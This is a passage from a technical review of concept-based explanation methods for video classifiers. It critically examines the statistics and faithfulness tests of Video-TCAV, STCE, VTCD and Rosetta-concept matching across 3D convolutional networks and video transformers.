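The calculation also assumes that the videos are independent, which they often aren't. For example, 30 clips of one UCF101 class could come from only five groups of related clips. A researcher would then learn much less from them than from 30 unrelated videos.

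Methods that discover concepts can also miss a concept entirely when the sample is small. If an event occurs in 5% of videos, a random sample of 30 has a 21% chance of containing no examples of it. With 200 videos, the chance is negligible. A concept's absence from an explanation based on 30 clips is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

### What the remedies leave open

Repeating the analysis with new control sets is the best-studied remedy. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) prove that the variance of a CAV is inversely proportional to the number of controls. The variance of the TCAV score often doesn't fall this way, because effects close to zero can still change sign. Averaging the scores from ten separate control sets cuts this variance to about a tenth. With 300 control clips, ten sets of 30 should therefore give a more stable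 score than one set of 300. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed the pattern for images, tables, text and models that combine images with text, but they did not test video.

Saha and colleagues got a significant result with 10 other random sets, but this doesn't narrow the interval calculated above because only the controls changed, not the concept clips. Wenkmann and Garreau found that using more concept examples also makes the vector more stable, but they warn that a large set can still represent the concept badly.

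Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe data that resemble the training data. To check the match, they refitted only the last layer of the scene network on the probe photographs, with the network's own predictions as the target. The refitted network reproduced 75.7% of those predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. They treat these figures as upper limits on how much of the network's behaviour an explanation limited to labelled concepts could account for, because such an explanation has less information than the refitted layer.

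Video-TCAV follows the recommendation, since its clips come from the Kinetics test set. But clips that resemble the training data also share its correlations. If nearly every racket in Kinetics is on a court, more Kinetics clips won't separate rackets from courts. They also won't show whether the explanation holds for footage from other sources.

The third remedy is to report an interval with every score. The formula above accounts only for variation from the choice of class videos. For a fuller interval, researchers could randomly redraw the example clips, the controls and the class videos many times, refit the vector each time and report the spread of the scores. This interval would still not reflect any flaw that all the clips share, such as the padding around Video-TCAV's moving crops.

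Detecting a shared flaw requires replacing the example clips with clips from another source. No published study seems to have done this for a video network, though it would require no new training. A researcher could build "moving racket" from badminton videos or from the "Tennis Swing" clips in UCF101, keep the Kinetics network and the 30 tennis videos the same, and measure how much the score changes.

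## Does one method give the same picture across 3D convolutional networks and datasets?

Ramaswamy and colleagues got two different explanations of one scene classifier when they used two collections of photographs. In *Spatial Temporal Concept Based Explanation of 3D ConvNets*, Ji, Wang and Kato instead kept the method the same and changed the video classifier. They ran their method, STCE (spatial-temporal concept-based explanation), on three 3D convolutional networks and two datasets. No other group appears to have repeated the comparison since 2023.

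### How STCE finds concepts

STCE extends ACE, a method for photographs that Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). Instead of relying on examples collected by hand, as TCAV does, ACE cuts up pictures of a class and groups the pieces that a network represents similarly. Each group then serves as the example set for a concept. STCE does the same with clips, one class at a time:

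1. An algorithm called 3D SLIC groups neighbouring voxels of similar colour into supervoxels. It runs three times on each of 200 training videos, producing 15, 50 and 80 supervoxels. The coarse cuts can capture a whole person and the fine ones a hand or a texture.
2. If two supervoxels from the same video overlap by more than half (the volume they share divided by the volume they cover together), STCE discards one of them.
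3. STCE resizes each remaining supervoxel to the network's input size, fills the space around it with grey and records the activations in a late layer.
4. It groups these activations into 25 clusters and keeps the 40 supervoxels closest to the centre of each. Each cluster is a concept.
5. It fits a CAV that separates the concept's supervoxels from random HMDB51 videos. The concept's importance score is its TCAV score.

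The three cuts yield 145 supervoxels per video, or 29,000 for the class before duplicates are removed. STCE keeps at most 1,000 of them, so a movement that is rare in the class probably won't become a concept.

For the Kinetics class "bending back", the top two concepts in C3D showed bodies and the bending movement, and scored 0.94 and 0.89. The bottom two showed mostly background and scored 0.26 and 0.25. Both of these scores are well below the neutral 0.5, so the network may use the concepts as evidence against bending back, although Ji, Wang and Kato describe them as the least important concepts.

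The controls are also a weakness. The concept examples are cut-outs surrounded by grey, while the controls are whole videos, so a linear classifier could separate the two largely by the grey area. Every CAV would then point partly towards "mostly grey". This can't fully determine the scores, because they range from 0.25 to 0.94 within one class, but it may distort the ranking. Random supervoxels with the same grey filling would be better controls.

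Segmenting the video by colour also limits which concepts STCE can find. A supervoxel has to be connected, so if a racket moves further than its own width between two frames, 3D SLIC may split it into separate pieces. Slow movements of large things, such as a bending back, are easier to capture in one piece.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's concepts by asking 30 people to find the odd one out among six image pieces, and they were right 99% of the time. Ji, Wang and Kato report no such test for video clips, so concept names such as "watch" and "left hand" are their own interpretations.

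### Adding and removing concepts

To check whether the importance scores match what the networks rely on, Ji, Wang and Kato rebuilt test videos concept by concept. They cut each video into supervoxels and assigned each piece to the concept with the closest cluster centre. Starting from a blank video, they pasted in all the pieces of the highest-scoring concept, then those of the next, up to five concepts, and classified the result after every step. In one "checking watch" video, the watch appears first and then the left hand. They repeated this with concepts in random order and with the lowest-scoring concepts first. They also did the reverse, blanking out up to five concepts from the whole video.

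The three networks were C3D, R3D-18 and I3D. R3D-18 has 18 layers, with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. I3D is an image network whose filters have been extended to cover time as well as space. Ji, Wang and Kato trained each network from scratch on 6,846 videos from ten randomly chosen Kinetics-700 classes and tested it on 480 others, using the middle 16 frames of each video. Because the networks only learned to distinguish ten actions, their explanations may not apply to versions trained on all 700 classes.

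For KTH, they trained only C3D and tested it on 863 videos. They explained it twice, first with the settings above and then with fewer pieces and concepts. The table gives the accuracy in per cent after adding or removing five concepts.

| Network and dataset | Whole video | Add top 5 | Add random 5 | Add least 5 | Remove top 5 | Remove random 5 | Remove least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
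| C3D, Kinetics | 79.6 | 58.5 | 55.8 | 52.3 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 47.7 |
| R3D-18, Kinetics | 75.6 | 46.7 | 41.3 | 41.5 | 24.4 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| I3D, Kinetics | 85.6 | 61.9 | 56.7 | 55.8 | 41.9 | 44.0 | 46.3 |
| C3D, KTH, same settings | 91.3 | 46.2 | 32.9 | 31.9 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 81.2 |
| C3D, KTH, fewer pieces | 91.3 | 73.8 | 71.8 | 68.4 | 59.7 | 69.2 | 71.7 |

In every row, adding the top concepts gives the highest accuracy and removing them gives the lowest, as expected if the ranking is faithful.

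### Are the gaps on Kinetics large enough?

When five concepts are added on Kinetics, the top ones beat the least important by 30 videos out of 480 for C3D, 25 for R3D-18 and 29 for I3D. The standard error of C3D's 58.5% is

√(0.585 × 0.415 / 480) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. If the top and least important concepts had been tested on separate sets of videos, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.2 points. The three gaps would then be 1.6 to 2.0 standard errors, which is not quite enough to rule out chance by the usual threshold.

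Both accuracies come from the same videos, so the precision of the difference between them depends on how many videos the network classified correctly in only one of the two conditions. Ji, Wang and Kato don't report that number. Suppose C3D classified 65 videos correctly only with the top concepts and 35 only with the least important ones. The difference of 30 would then be three standard errors, since the standard error is roughly the square root of the 100 videos that changed. If the counts were 135 and 105, the same difference would be less than two standard errors. All three networks show a difference in the same direction, which supports the result, but they were tested on the same videos and so aren't independent evidence.

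The ranking looks worse with fewer concepts. With only one concept, I3D was 23.3% accurate using the top concept, 25.8% using a random one and 25.4% using the least important. C3D was also slightly more accurate with the least important concept (23.3%) than with the top one (22.3%). These differences amount to at most 12 videos and could easily be chance, but they give no sign that the top concept is more informative on its own. R3D-18 scored between 9.8% and 11.7% for all three choices, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Across every step of both tests for the three networks, the top concepts did better than the least important in 26 of 30 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than 30 independent comparisons would give, because each step builds on the one before.

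The gaps between high- and low-scoring concepts are small, even if they are real. In C3D and I3D, the five top concepts restore more than 70% of the whole-video accuracy and the five lowest-scoring restore about 65%, although Ji, Wang and Kato conclude that the lowest-scoring concepts offer very little information. They also stress that R3D-18 keeps only about 30% of its accuracy without the top five concepts, a fall from 75.6% to 24.4%, but removing five random concepts lowers it to 28.1%. Across the three networks, removing the five least important concepts lowers accuracy about 90% as much as removing the top five.

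Part of the reason may be that removing concepts blanks so much of the video. If the test videos were segmented at all three resolutions, as in ACE, each voxel belongs to up to three supervoxels and goes blank when any one of them is removed. If the 25 concepts were equal in size and the three segmentations were independent, removing five concepts would leave a voxel visible with probability 0.8³, or 0.51, so about half the video would be blank whichever five were chosen. Concepts also differ in size, and Ji, Wang and Kato did not make the three removal orders blank equal areas.

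### What masking does to a network

STCE's test is open to an objection to deleting pixels that Hiley and colleagues report, because the networks had never seen clips with holes in training. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this problem with photographs in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. When they blacked out half of each picture, the predictions of the convolutional network ResNet-50 skewed towards answers such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. The network's predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant squares first.

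In a removal test of four explanations, one of them random, all four changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate. R3D-18's results look similar. A vision transformer can skip the missing squares altogether, and in the same test on such a network, the explanation produced for it clearly beat the random one. So masking was probably a large part of why the test barely separated the explanations on ResNet-50. Masking may have spoiled the explanations as well as the test, because LIME, the method that produced them, also masks parts of the picture. STCE is open to both problems, since it forms its concepts from cut-outs on grey.

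Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem with video in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*. One of their networks was R(2+1)D-18, a close relative of R3D-18 that takes clips of the same size. Tests that remove pixels were much less reliable than tests that add them. In one example, they deleted 20% of a clip's pixels, either at random or where a Grad-CAM heatmap was strongest. Random deletion left the clip easier for a person to recognise but lowered the network's score more. They suspect that small scattered holes mislead the network even in unimportant parts of the picture. Removing irregular pieces that follow the image was slightly more reliable than removing squares, which favours STCE a little. Still, the table's "add" columns are probably more reliable than its "remove" columns.

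Masking can also push predictions towards a particular class. In an example from Sridhar, Xue and Wong's *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), masking irrelevant regions of a brain scan changed a network's prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They leave the network unchanged and fit a simple correction to its output scores, so that its prediction for a masked input matches its prediction for the whole one. They recommend a separate correction for each amount of masking, because the bias varies with how much is masked. The method reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, but they didn't test it on video. For a ten-class network, each correction has only 110 numbers to fit, so trying it on STCE's networks would take little compute.

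A more compute-intensive remedy is to retrain the network on masked inputs, as *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes. For STCE this would mean training 30 new networks per architecture, one for each combination of five steps, three orders, and adding or removing. It would also test these new networks instead of the one the analyst wanted to explain. But retraining can work for video. Li, Wang and colleagues retrained R(2+1)D-18 on clips from 24 UCF101 classes that kept only the pixels each heatmap method ranked highest. With 5% or 10% of the pixels left, their own method clearly outperformed the others.

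Retraining doesn't help when several parts of a clip carry the same information, because accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. ACE sometimes split one thing into several concepts, such as the sea into wavy, calm and shiny sea. STCE could likewise divide a bending body among several concepts, and removing one would then have little effect.

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) still used masking in *READ*, replacing pixels with the dataset's average colour to test heatmaps of VideoMamba, a newer type of video network. For comparison, they included a random map and one that always favours the centre of the frame. They scored each map by how much better the network did when the highest-ranked regions were added first than when they were removed first. On SSv2, the centre map scored 0.10 for regions within the frame, compared with −0.03 for the random map and 0.28 for Layer-CAM,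 a method similar to Grad-CAM. Beating a random order is therefore a weak test, because even a map that ignores the network can do it. A tougher control for STCE would rank the concepts by size or by closeness to the centre.

### KTH needed different settings

With the settings used for Kinetics, C3D reached 46.2% accuracy on KTH from the top five concepts, about half its accuracy on whole videos. Ji, Wang and Kato attributed this to KTH's low resolution and large blank backgrounds, which left many concepts with little but background. They cut the videos into 15, 30 and 60 pieces instead of 15, 50 and 80, and grouped the pieces into 15 concepts instead of 25. Accuracy from the top five concepts rose to 73.8%, about 80% of the whole-video figure, and the pieces from "boxing" videos became easier to recognise. They concluded that networks get more information from large concepts when video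 resolution is low.

Some of this gain is automatic, because five concepts are a third of 15 but only a fifth of 25. It is fairer to compare five of 25 with three of 15:

| C3D on KTH, a fifth of the concepts added | Top | Random | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 25 concepts | 46.2 | 32.9 | 31.9 |
| 3 of 15 concepts | 66.6 | 59.7 | 48.4 |

The larger pieces still give higher accuracy, but random concepts gain even more than top ones. So the new settings make all the concepts more informative, but the evidence that they improve the ranking is mixed. The lead of top concepts over random ones shrank from 13.3 points to 2.0 when five concepts were added, but grew from 4.3 to 9.5 when five were removed.

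The ranking is still clearer on KTH than on Kinetics. With the original settings, adding the top five concepts beats adding the least important five by 14.4 points, or about six standard errors if the 863 videos are independent. They aren't fully independent, because KTH has only 25 people, each appearing in about 96 clips, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

KTH's plain backgrounds are a likely reason. A low-scoring concept in KTH can be an empty wall, while the background of a Kinetics video may show a kitchen or a gym that helps identify the action. KTH therefore mainly tests whether STCE ranks a person above an empty background. The plain backgrounds also make removal harder to interpret. Cutting out a walking person leaves a hole in that person's shape, and C3D may be able to recognise the action from the hole. This could be why it still classified 70.5% of the videos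 correctly without its top five concepts.

Ghorbani and colleagues chose the original settings (15, 50 and 80 segments, 25 clusters and 40 pieces per cluster) for ImageNet photographs and a network called Inception-V3, not for video. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), a tool for exploring image classifiers, uses the same three segment counts by default but groups the pieces into ten concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues suggested tuning the settings for each class, since a scene in nature may contain fewer concepts than a city street.

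Ji, Wang and Kato compared their two settings only for C3D on KTH, and they changed the number of pieces and the number of concepts together, so it is unclear which change mattered or whether results on Kinetics would have improved too. Anyone who applies STCE to a third dataset has to choose the settings again, and the choice affects which concepts the method extracts.

### Did the networks share any concepts?

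STCE groups pieces of video by each network's own activations, so C3D, R3D-18 and I3D each had a separate set of 25 concepts for each of the ten Kinetics classes, or 750 across the three networks. Ji, Wang and Kato did not match concepts between networks. The table compares accuracies after adding or removing each network's own top five concepts. If C3D recognised "bending back" by the body and R3D-18 recognised it by a gym mat, the accuracies could look the same. The study shows that the method runs on three networks and two datasets, but it doesn't test whether the same concepts are present or matter in each.

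C3D and at least one of the other networks may rely on similar things for the class "bending back". A June 2022 version of the study, which covered R3D-18 and I3D but not C3D, also found that the top concepts for this class were body parts and the bending action. But a few chosen pictures can't show how often the networks agree, and the later paper doesn't count as a repetition for R3D-18 and I3D because it reprints the same figures.

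It is also unclear from the accuracies which network depends most on its concepts. R3D-18 lost the most accuracy when its top five concepts were removed, but also when five random concepts were removed, so it may simply be more sensitive than the other networks to missing parts of the video.

A direct comparison would be fairly easy and require no new training. 3D SLIC uses only colour and position, so it cuts a given video into the same pieces whichever network is being explained. An analyst could take the pieces that belong to C3D's top five concepts for a class and count how many also belong to R3D-18's top five. If the concepts were equally large and the two rankings unrelated, about a fifth of them would. A much larger overlap would mean that the same parts of the video rank highly for both networks.

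*Spatial-Temporal Concept-based Explanation of 3D CNNs and Its Application* (Ji, Wang and Kato, 2023), a later paper by the same researchers, applied STCE to a different task. This task, social relation atmosphere recognition, concerns the mood between people rather than the action they perform.

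## What has to change when the classifier is a transformer?

Ji, Wang and Kato tested STCE only on 3D convolutional networks. Kowal and colleagues developed Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD) for video transformers in 2024. Like STCE, it cuts clips into pieces, groups similar pieces into concepts, and ranks the concepts by their effect on the output, but each step needed a new technique.

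Kowal and colleagues concentrated on two networks, VideoMAE and TCOW. VideoMAE was trained to classify the actions in SSv2. TCOW is a tracker, not a classifier, and was trained on Kubric, a set of 4,000 computer-generated videos. Given an object's outline in the first frame, TCOW marks where the object is in every later frame, even while a pot or a box hides it. Its performance measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the area they cover together.

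### Cutting up features instead of pixels

STCE segments videos by colour and then runs the network again on every piece it keeps. Colour boundaries may have little to do with what the network represents. A sleeve and a bare forearm differ in colour, but a layer may represent both as "arm". Many image methods use random crops instead, but a video has far too many possible crops to try.

VTCD runs the network once on each clip and cuts up the features. It does this separately for every attention head:

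1. It takes the head's keys. A head decides how much one token should draw on another by comparing the first token's "query" with the second token's "key", both of which are lists of numbers. Kowal and colleagues chose keys because earlier work on images found that they form the most meaningful groups.
2. It arranges the keys in a grid by height, width and time, matching the patches of the clip.
3. SLIC, the algorithm that STCE applies to colours, groups neighbouring tokens with similar keys into about 12 connected regions. These are the tubelets.
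4. It averages the keys within each tubelet, so that a single list of numbers represents the tubelet.

With 30 clips, each head yields up to 360 tubelets. VideoMAE has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 30 runs of the network can produce about 50,000 tubelets. STCE would need a separate run for each piece.

However, the tubelets are too coarse to follow the edge of a racket, because each VideoMAE token covers 16 by 16 pixels over two frames. Averaging also discards the order of events within a tubelet. A concept such as "letting go" can survive only if the keys of individual tokens already encode the event, or if the tubelet changes shape when the event happens.

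Kubric includes the true outline of every object, so Kowal and colleagues could check some of TCOW's concepts. They took the concept that best matched each kind of object and measured the overlap (IoU, in per cent):

| | Tracked object | Objects in front of it | Containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best concept from random crops | 3.0 | 31.5 | 43.3 |
| Best concept from tubelets | 19.2 | 69.7 | 73.8 |
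| TCOW's own output | 36.8 | 76.8 | 78.2 |

Tubelets clearly beat crops. Kowal and colleagues report that VTCD reaches up to 94% of TCOW's performance for containers. For the tracked object, it reaches only about half.

### Grouping features that can be negative

Several recent image methods group pieces with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes each piece as a sum of concepts in amounts of zero or more, such as 0.9 of "racket" plus 0.2 of "arm". NMF requires data without negative numbers. Many convolutional networks produce such data because they replace every negative activation with zero. Kowal and colleagues explain that transformers instead use GELU, a function that can output negative values. VTCD's keys would contain negative values anyway, because a layer computes them as weighted sums and doesn't remove the negatives.

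VTCD therefore uses convex NMF, which Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, designed for data of either sign. If each column of a matrix X is one tubelet, the method looks for W and G such that

X ≈ XWGᵀ

W and G contain no negative numbers, and each column of W adds up to 1, so each column of XW is a weighted average of real tubelets. This average serves as the centre of a concept. G gives the amount of each concept in each tubelet. The algorithm adjusts W and G in turn to reduce the squared error, ‖X − XWGᵀ‖².

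Suppose two tubelets have the keys (2, −1) and (4, −1). With equal weights, their concept is centred at (3, −1). Ordinary NMF cannot produce the −1 because it only multiplies and adds non-negative numbers.

Kowal and colleagues give a formula of the same form, ‖T − TGC‖², but put the tubelets in the rows of T. Taken literally, their formula would average features instead of tubelets. The version above follows Ding and colleagues, and anyone reimplementing VTCD should check the matrix's orientation.

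It is unclear how much this change improves the concepts. In a small example with seven data points, Ding and colleagues found the same two groups, with almost identical centres, using convex NMF and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that also works with negative numbers. Unlike k-means, convex NMF allows a tubelet to belong partly to several concepts, but Kowal and colleagues didn't test whether that helps.

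VTCD removes one arbitrary choice. STCE needs the number of concepts in advance, whereas VTCD chooses it for each head by adding clusters until the grouping stops improving much.

### Masking many concepts at once

The usual way to measure a concept's importance is to blank the concept and see how much performance drops. This often fails in a transformer. Each head reads from a shared representation of the tokens and adds its result back, so blanking part of one head leaves the rest of the representation intact. Other heads may also carry the same information.

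In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) showed that removing a single attention head from a language model can have little effect. They removed each of the 96 heads in one part of a translation network, one at a time. Only eight removals significantly changed translation quality, and half of those improved it.

Kowal and colleagues' solution is Concept Randomized Importance Sampling (CRIS). It draws a random set containing a large share of all the concepts, blanks them in every layer at once and records the loss of performance. After K such sets, the importance of concept i is

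sᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ (P − Pₖ) mᵢₖ

where P is the performance with nothing masked, Pₖ is the performance with set k masked, and mᵢₖ is 1 if set k contains concept i and 0 if it doesn't. Kowal and colleagues used 4,000 sets for VideoMAE and 8,000 for TCOW, whose scores took longer to settle.

For example, suppose a network has four concepts and is 80% accurate. Concepts A and B both follow the racket, and either is enough, but accuracy drops to 20% without both. Concept C marks the lines of the court, and losing it costs 6 points as long as A or B remains. Concept D does nothing. Masking every possible pair gives:

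| Masked pair | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 60 |
| A and C | 74 | 6 |
| A and D | 80 | 0 |
| B and C | 74 | 6 |
| B and D | 80 | 0 |
| C and D | 74 | 6 |

The score for A is (60 + 6 + 0) / 6 = 11, and B gets the same. C scores (6 + 6 + 6) / 6 = 3, and D scores (0 + 0 + 6) / 6 = 1. Masking one concept at a time would have given A and B a score of zero and ranked the court lines first.

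D scores 1 only because it was once masked together with C. A positive CRIS score therefore doesn't mean that a concept has any effect, and only the ranking is informative. Even the ranking needs many sets, because with few sets a concept can rank too high just from being masked together with concepts that have a large effect.

### How faithful are the rankings?

Kowal and colleagues ran their removal test, in both orders, on VTCD and on two versions of a method based on random crops, one using single-concept masking and the other using CRIS. The table shows the area under the performance curve over the whole removal run. If a ranking is faithful, this area should be low when the most important concepts are removed first and high when the least important are removed first.

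| Pieces and importance method | TCOW, most important first | TCOW, least important first | VideoMAE, most important first | VideoMAE, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops, single-concept masking | 0.174 | 0.274 | 0.240 | 0.300 |
| Random crops, CRIS | 0.166 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.607 |
| Tubelets, CRIS (VTCD) | 0.102 | 0.288 | 0.094 | 0.625 |

VTCD has the best figure in every column, but the reason differs between the networks. On VideoMAE, most of the gain came from CRIS, the new importance score. It widened the gap between the two removal orders from 0.06 with single-concept masking to 0.45, and tubelets, the new way of cutting up clips, added a further 0.08. On TCOW, most of the gain came from tubelets, which widened the gap by 0.07, compared with 0.02 for CRIS. CRIS might therefore have seemed to add little if it had been tested only on TCOW.

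Kowal and colleagues also compared CRIS with integrated gradients, which adds up how sensitive the output is to an activation as the activation grows from zero to its actual value. Ranking by integrated gradients did about as well as CRIS on TCOW but much worse on VideoMAE, which was tested on ten randomly chosen SSv2 classes. The best way to estimate importance therefore depends on the model. Two networks are too few to show whether the difference comes from the task, the training data or something else.

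This is relevant to the tennis study because Video-TCAV's scores also come from gradients in a video transformer. TCAV uses only the sign of the gradient along a direction in a whole layer, so the failure on VideoMAE may not apply to it. But no one has masked the moving racket to check how important it is to Video Swin.

The comparison may also favour CRIS somewhat. CRIS ranks concepts by blanking many of them together and measuring the loss of performance, and the test does the same. Integrated gradients also starts from blanked activations, but it doesn't try random combinations of blanked concepts. If blanked activations disturb the network because they are unlike anything in its training, as with the masked pixels in STCE, CRIS will partly measure that disturbance and then do well on a test that contains it. This wouldn't explain why integrated gradients did about as well as CRIS on TCOW,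 so it probably isn't the full explanation.

No other group appears to have repeated these tests since 2024. Kowal's 2025 dissertation, *Disentangling Visual Concepts Across Space and Time*, reprints the same figures. In a 2026 experiment, Li and colleagues erased directions that depend on more than one frame from VideoMAE, V-JEPA2 and TimeSformer, and compared the effect on SSv2 classification with that of erasing directions that depend on a single frame. Here too, the effects of removal differed between models.

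### Pruning heads for six "spill" classes

CRIS can also rank whole attention heads. Kowal and colleagues used it to rank VideoMAE's heads on training clips from six SSv2 classes in which something spills, such as "spilling something onto something" and "pouring something into something until it overflows". They then removed the least important heads and tested the network on validation clips.

| Heads removed | Accuracy (%) | Computation (billion operations) |
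|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 180.5 |
| A third | 41.4 | 121.5 |
| Half | 37.8 | 91.1 |

Removing a third of the heads raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and removing half left it almost unchanged. This supports CRIS, because the ranking held up on clips that hadn't been used to produce it. It also means VideoMAE can recognise spills without many of its heads.

Higher accuracy on the six spill classes doesn't show that the pruned network is a better classifier. Kowal and colleagues suggest that pruning makes the predictions more robust by removing concepts irrelevant to the chosen classes. But the pruned network may just label more clips as "spilling". It would then get more of the spills right while mislabelling clips of ordinary pouring, and accuracy on the spill classes alone wouldn't reveal those mistakes. The same could be true of their finding that VideoMAE's accuracy on a target class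 rose when they removed up to 70% of the least important concepts. Accuracy on the other 168 classes would show whether this happened, but they don't report it.

They also don't report the effect of removing a third of the heads at random. That control matters because transformers often have more heads than they need. Michel and colleagues removed about 20% of the heads from their translation network and 40% from BERT, a language model, without a noticeable loss in performance, though they too chose the least important heads.

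Michel and colleagues also measured the effect of removing each head on a second dataset. In both models, heads that mattered on one dataset tended to matter on the other, with a correlation above 0.5 between the effects. A similar test for VideoMAE could apply the SSv2 head ranking to spill clips from another source, but no one seems to have tried it.

### The important layers differ

Kowal and colleagues averaged the importance rankings of the concepts in each layer of VideoMAE and TCOW. In both networks, the first two layers mattered less than the middle ones. The most important layers in VideoMAE were the sixth and the twelfth (last). In TCOW, the third layer was by far the most important and the last was the least important. Kowal and colleagues suggest that a tracker like TCOW depends mainly on positions and objects, which appear in early layers, whereas telling similar actions apart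 requires the detailed events that appear in late layers.

An analyst who always examines a late layer, as STCE does, would therefore find important concepts in VideoMAE but miss most of those in TCOW. Layer averages can also hide individual concepts. TCOW's most important concept is in layer five, even though layer three has the highest average. That concept marks the tracked object and similar-looking objects in similar positions. The second most important concept, in layer nine, follows only the tracked object.

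From this, Kowal and colleagues infer that TCOW first picks out possible lookalikes and then uses them to avoid following the wrong object. The inference is plausible, but it is based on the order of the layers. Kowal acknowledges in the dissertation that there was no direct way to measure how much a concept in one layer contributes to a concept in a later one. Kowal and others have since built a method that measures this for image networks, but they haven't yet applied it to video.

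### Settings and concepts that don't fit in a tubelet

VTCD also needs adjusting for each model. SLIC groups tokens with similar features into tubelets, and its compactness setting controls how strongly it favors neat blocks. Lower values let tubelets follow the features into more irregular shapes. Kowal and colleagues tuned the setting on separate clips and chose 0.01 for TCOW, 0.1 for two versions of VideoMAE and 0.15 for InternVideo, a network trained on videos and images paired with text.

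Some of this fifteen-fold range may only reflect the size of the numbers in each network's keys, since SLIC weighs distances between keys against distances in space and time. Kowal and colleagues list the manual tuning as a limitation and don't report how changing the setting affects the concepts. Differences between these models' concepts may therefore come partly from their different settings.

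Like a heatmap, even a well-cut tubelet does not show whether the classifier relies on appearance or motion. In *TraCE*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) therefore call the concepts from such methods "untyped". They build motion concepts from the paths of moving points and keep them separate from concepts for objects and scenes.

Kowal and colleagues also admit that VTCD has difficulty with concepts that aren't confined to one part of the frame. Camera movement is an example, and video transformers do represent it. In *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to recognise it from the activations of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. The best scored above 90, where guessing gives 50 and a perfect result is 100.

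When a camera pans, the whole picture shifts, but SLIC still divides the clip into about a dozen compact regions. VTCD may then split the movement among several concepts, each of which seems to represent an object or a corner of the frame. If it does group all the regions into one concept, masking that concept removes the head's entire output, so the loss of performance doesn't measure the effect of camera movement in particular.

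## Do different video models learn the same concepts?

STCE and VTCD list each network's concepts separately, so researchers have to match the concepts by measurement to show that two networks share one. They first did this kind of matching with single neurons in image networks.

### Rosetta neurons

In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues searched eight image networks for neurons that respond to the same parts of the same pictures. Five of the networks analyse pictures (three are convolutional and two are transformers), and the other three generate them. The search compares a generator with one analysing network at a time:

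1. The generator makes 1,600 pictures, and the analysing network processes them.
2. Each neuron has a map of activations for every picture, with one value per location. The researchers resize the maps so that both networks' maps have the same grid.
3. They calculate the correlation between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other, across all locations and pictures. A correlation of 1 means that the two activations rise and fall together.
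4. They keep a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five closest matches.

A generator neuron with a partner in every analysing network counts as shared by all of them. Merging near-duplicates usually left about 50 concepts. For pictures of tench, a kind of fish, these included the fish and a person's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours and shading.

Some pairs could pass the last step by chance, because every neuron has a closest match, however poor. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, tested this by running a similar search on untrained networks, whose weights are random, and found very few matches. Most matches between trained networks must therefore come from training.

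They also found that larger models share more neurons, but not in proportion to their size. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction would fall by about 60%. A count of shared neurons therefore means little without the total. These results cover language and image models, not video models.

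### Matching regions instead of neurons

Kowal and colleagues argue that single neurons can't explain everything a network represents, because networks spread information over many neurons. They therefore matched whole VTCD concepts by the regions their tubelets cover. These regions can be compared across models because every model processes the same clips. They call a set of matching concepts, one from each model, a Rosetta concept.

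Their measure is intersection over union, extended from two regions to any number. For D models, it is

R = |B₁ ∩ … ∩ B_D| / |B₁ ∪ … ∪ B_D|

where B₁ is the region that the first model's concept covers, ∩ marks the patches that all the regions share and ∪ marks all the patches they cover.

Suppose that concepts from models A, B and C each cover four patches of a short clip:

| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
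|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | | | |
| B | | | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | |
| C | ■ | | | ■ | | ■ | ■ |

Regions A and B share patches 3 and 4 and together cover six patches, so their overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. The other two pairs also overlap by 0.33. But all three regions share only patch 4 and together cover seven patches, so the three-way overlap is 1/7, or 0.14.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of models. If four models had 100 concepts each, there would be 100 million ways to pick one from each. To reduce the work, Kowal and colleagues kept only the most important 15% of each model's concepts, as ranked by CRIS, and required an overlap above 0.15. In the example, every pair passes the overlap threshold, but the three-way match just fails.

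They applied the overlap filter to pairs first, then to sets of three and four, discarding any concept that had no match left. This shortcut loses no four-way matches, because a four-way overlap can never be higher than the overlap of any pair within it. Adding a region can only shrink the shared part and enlarge the total.

### Four models and 40 matches

The comparison covered four video transformers:

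| Model | Training data | Training task |
|---|---|---|
| TCOW | Kubric (computer-generated videos) | Track a marked object |
| Supervised VideoMAE | SSv2 | Classify actions |
| Self-supervised VideoMAE | SSv2 without labels | Fill in hidden patches |
| InternVideo | 12 million clips and 100 million image-text pairs | Match videos with text |

Kowal and colleagues ran VTCD on 30 videos, targeting two SSv2 classes, "rolling something across a flat surface" and "dropping something behind something". They found 40 four-way matches with a mean overlap of 17.1%, compared with 0.6% for all possible four-way combinations. They concluded that some representations are universal among the four models.

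They also examined matches between two, three and four models by eye, and what the concepts covered depended on their depth in the network:

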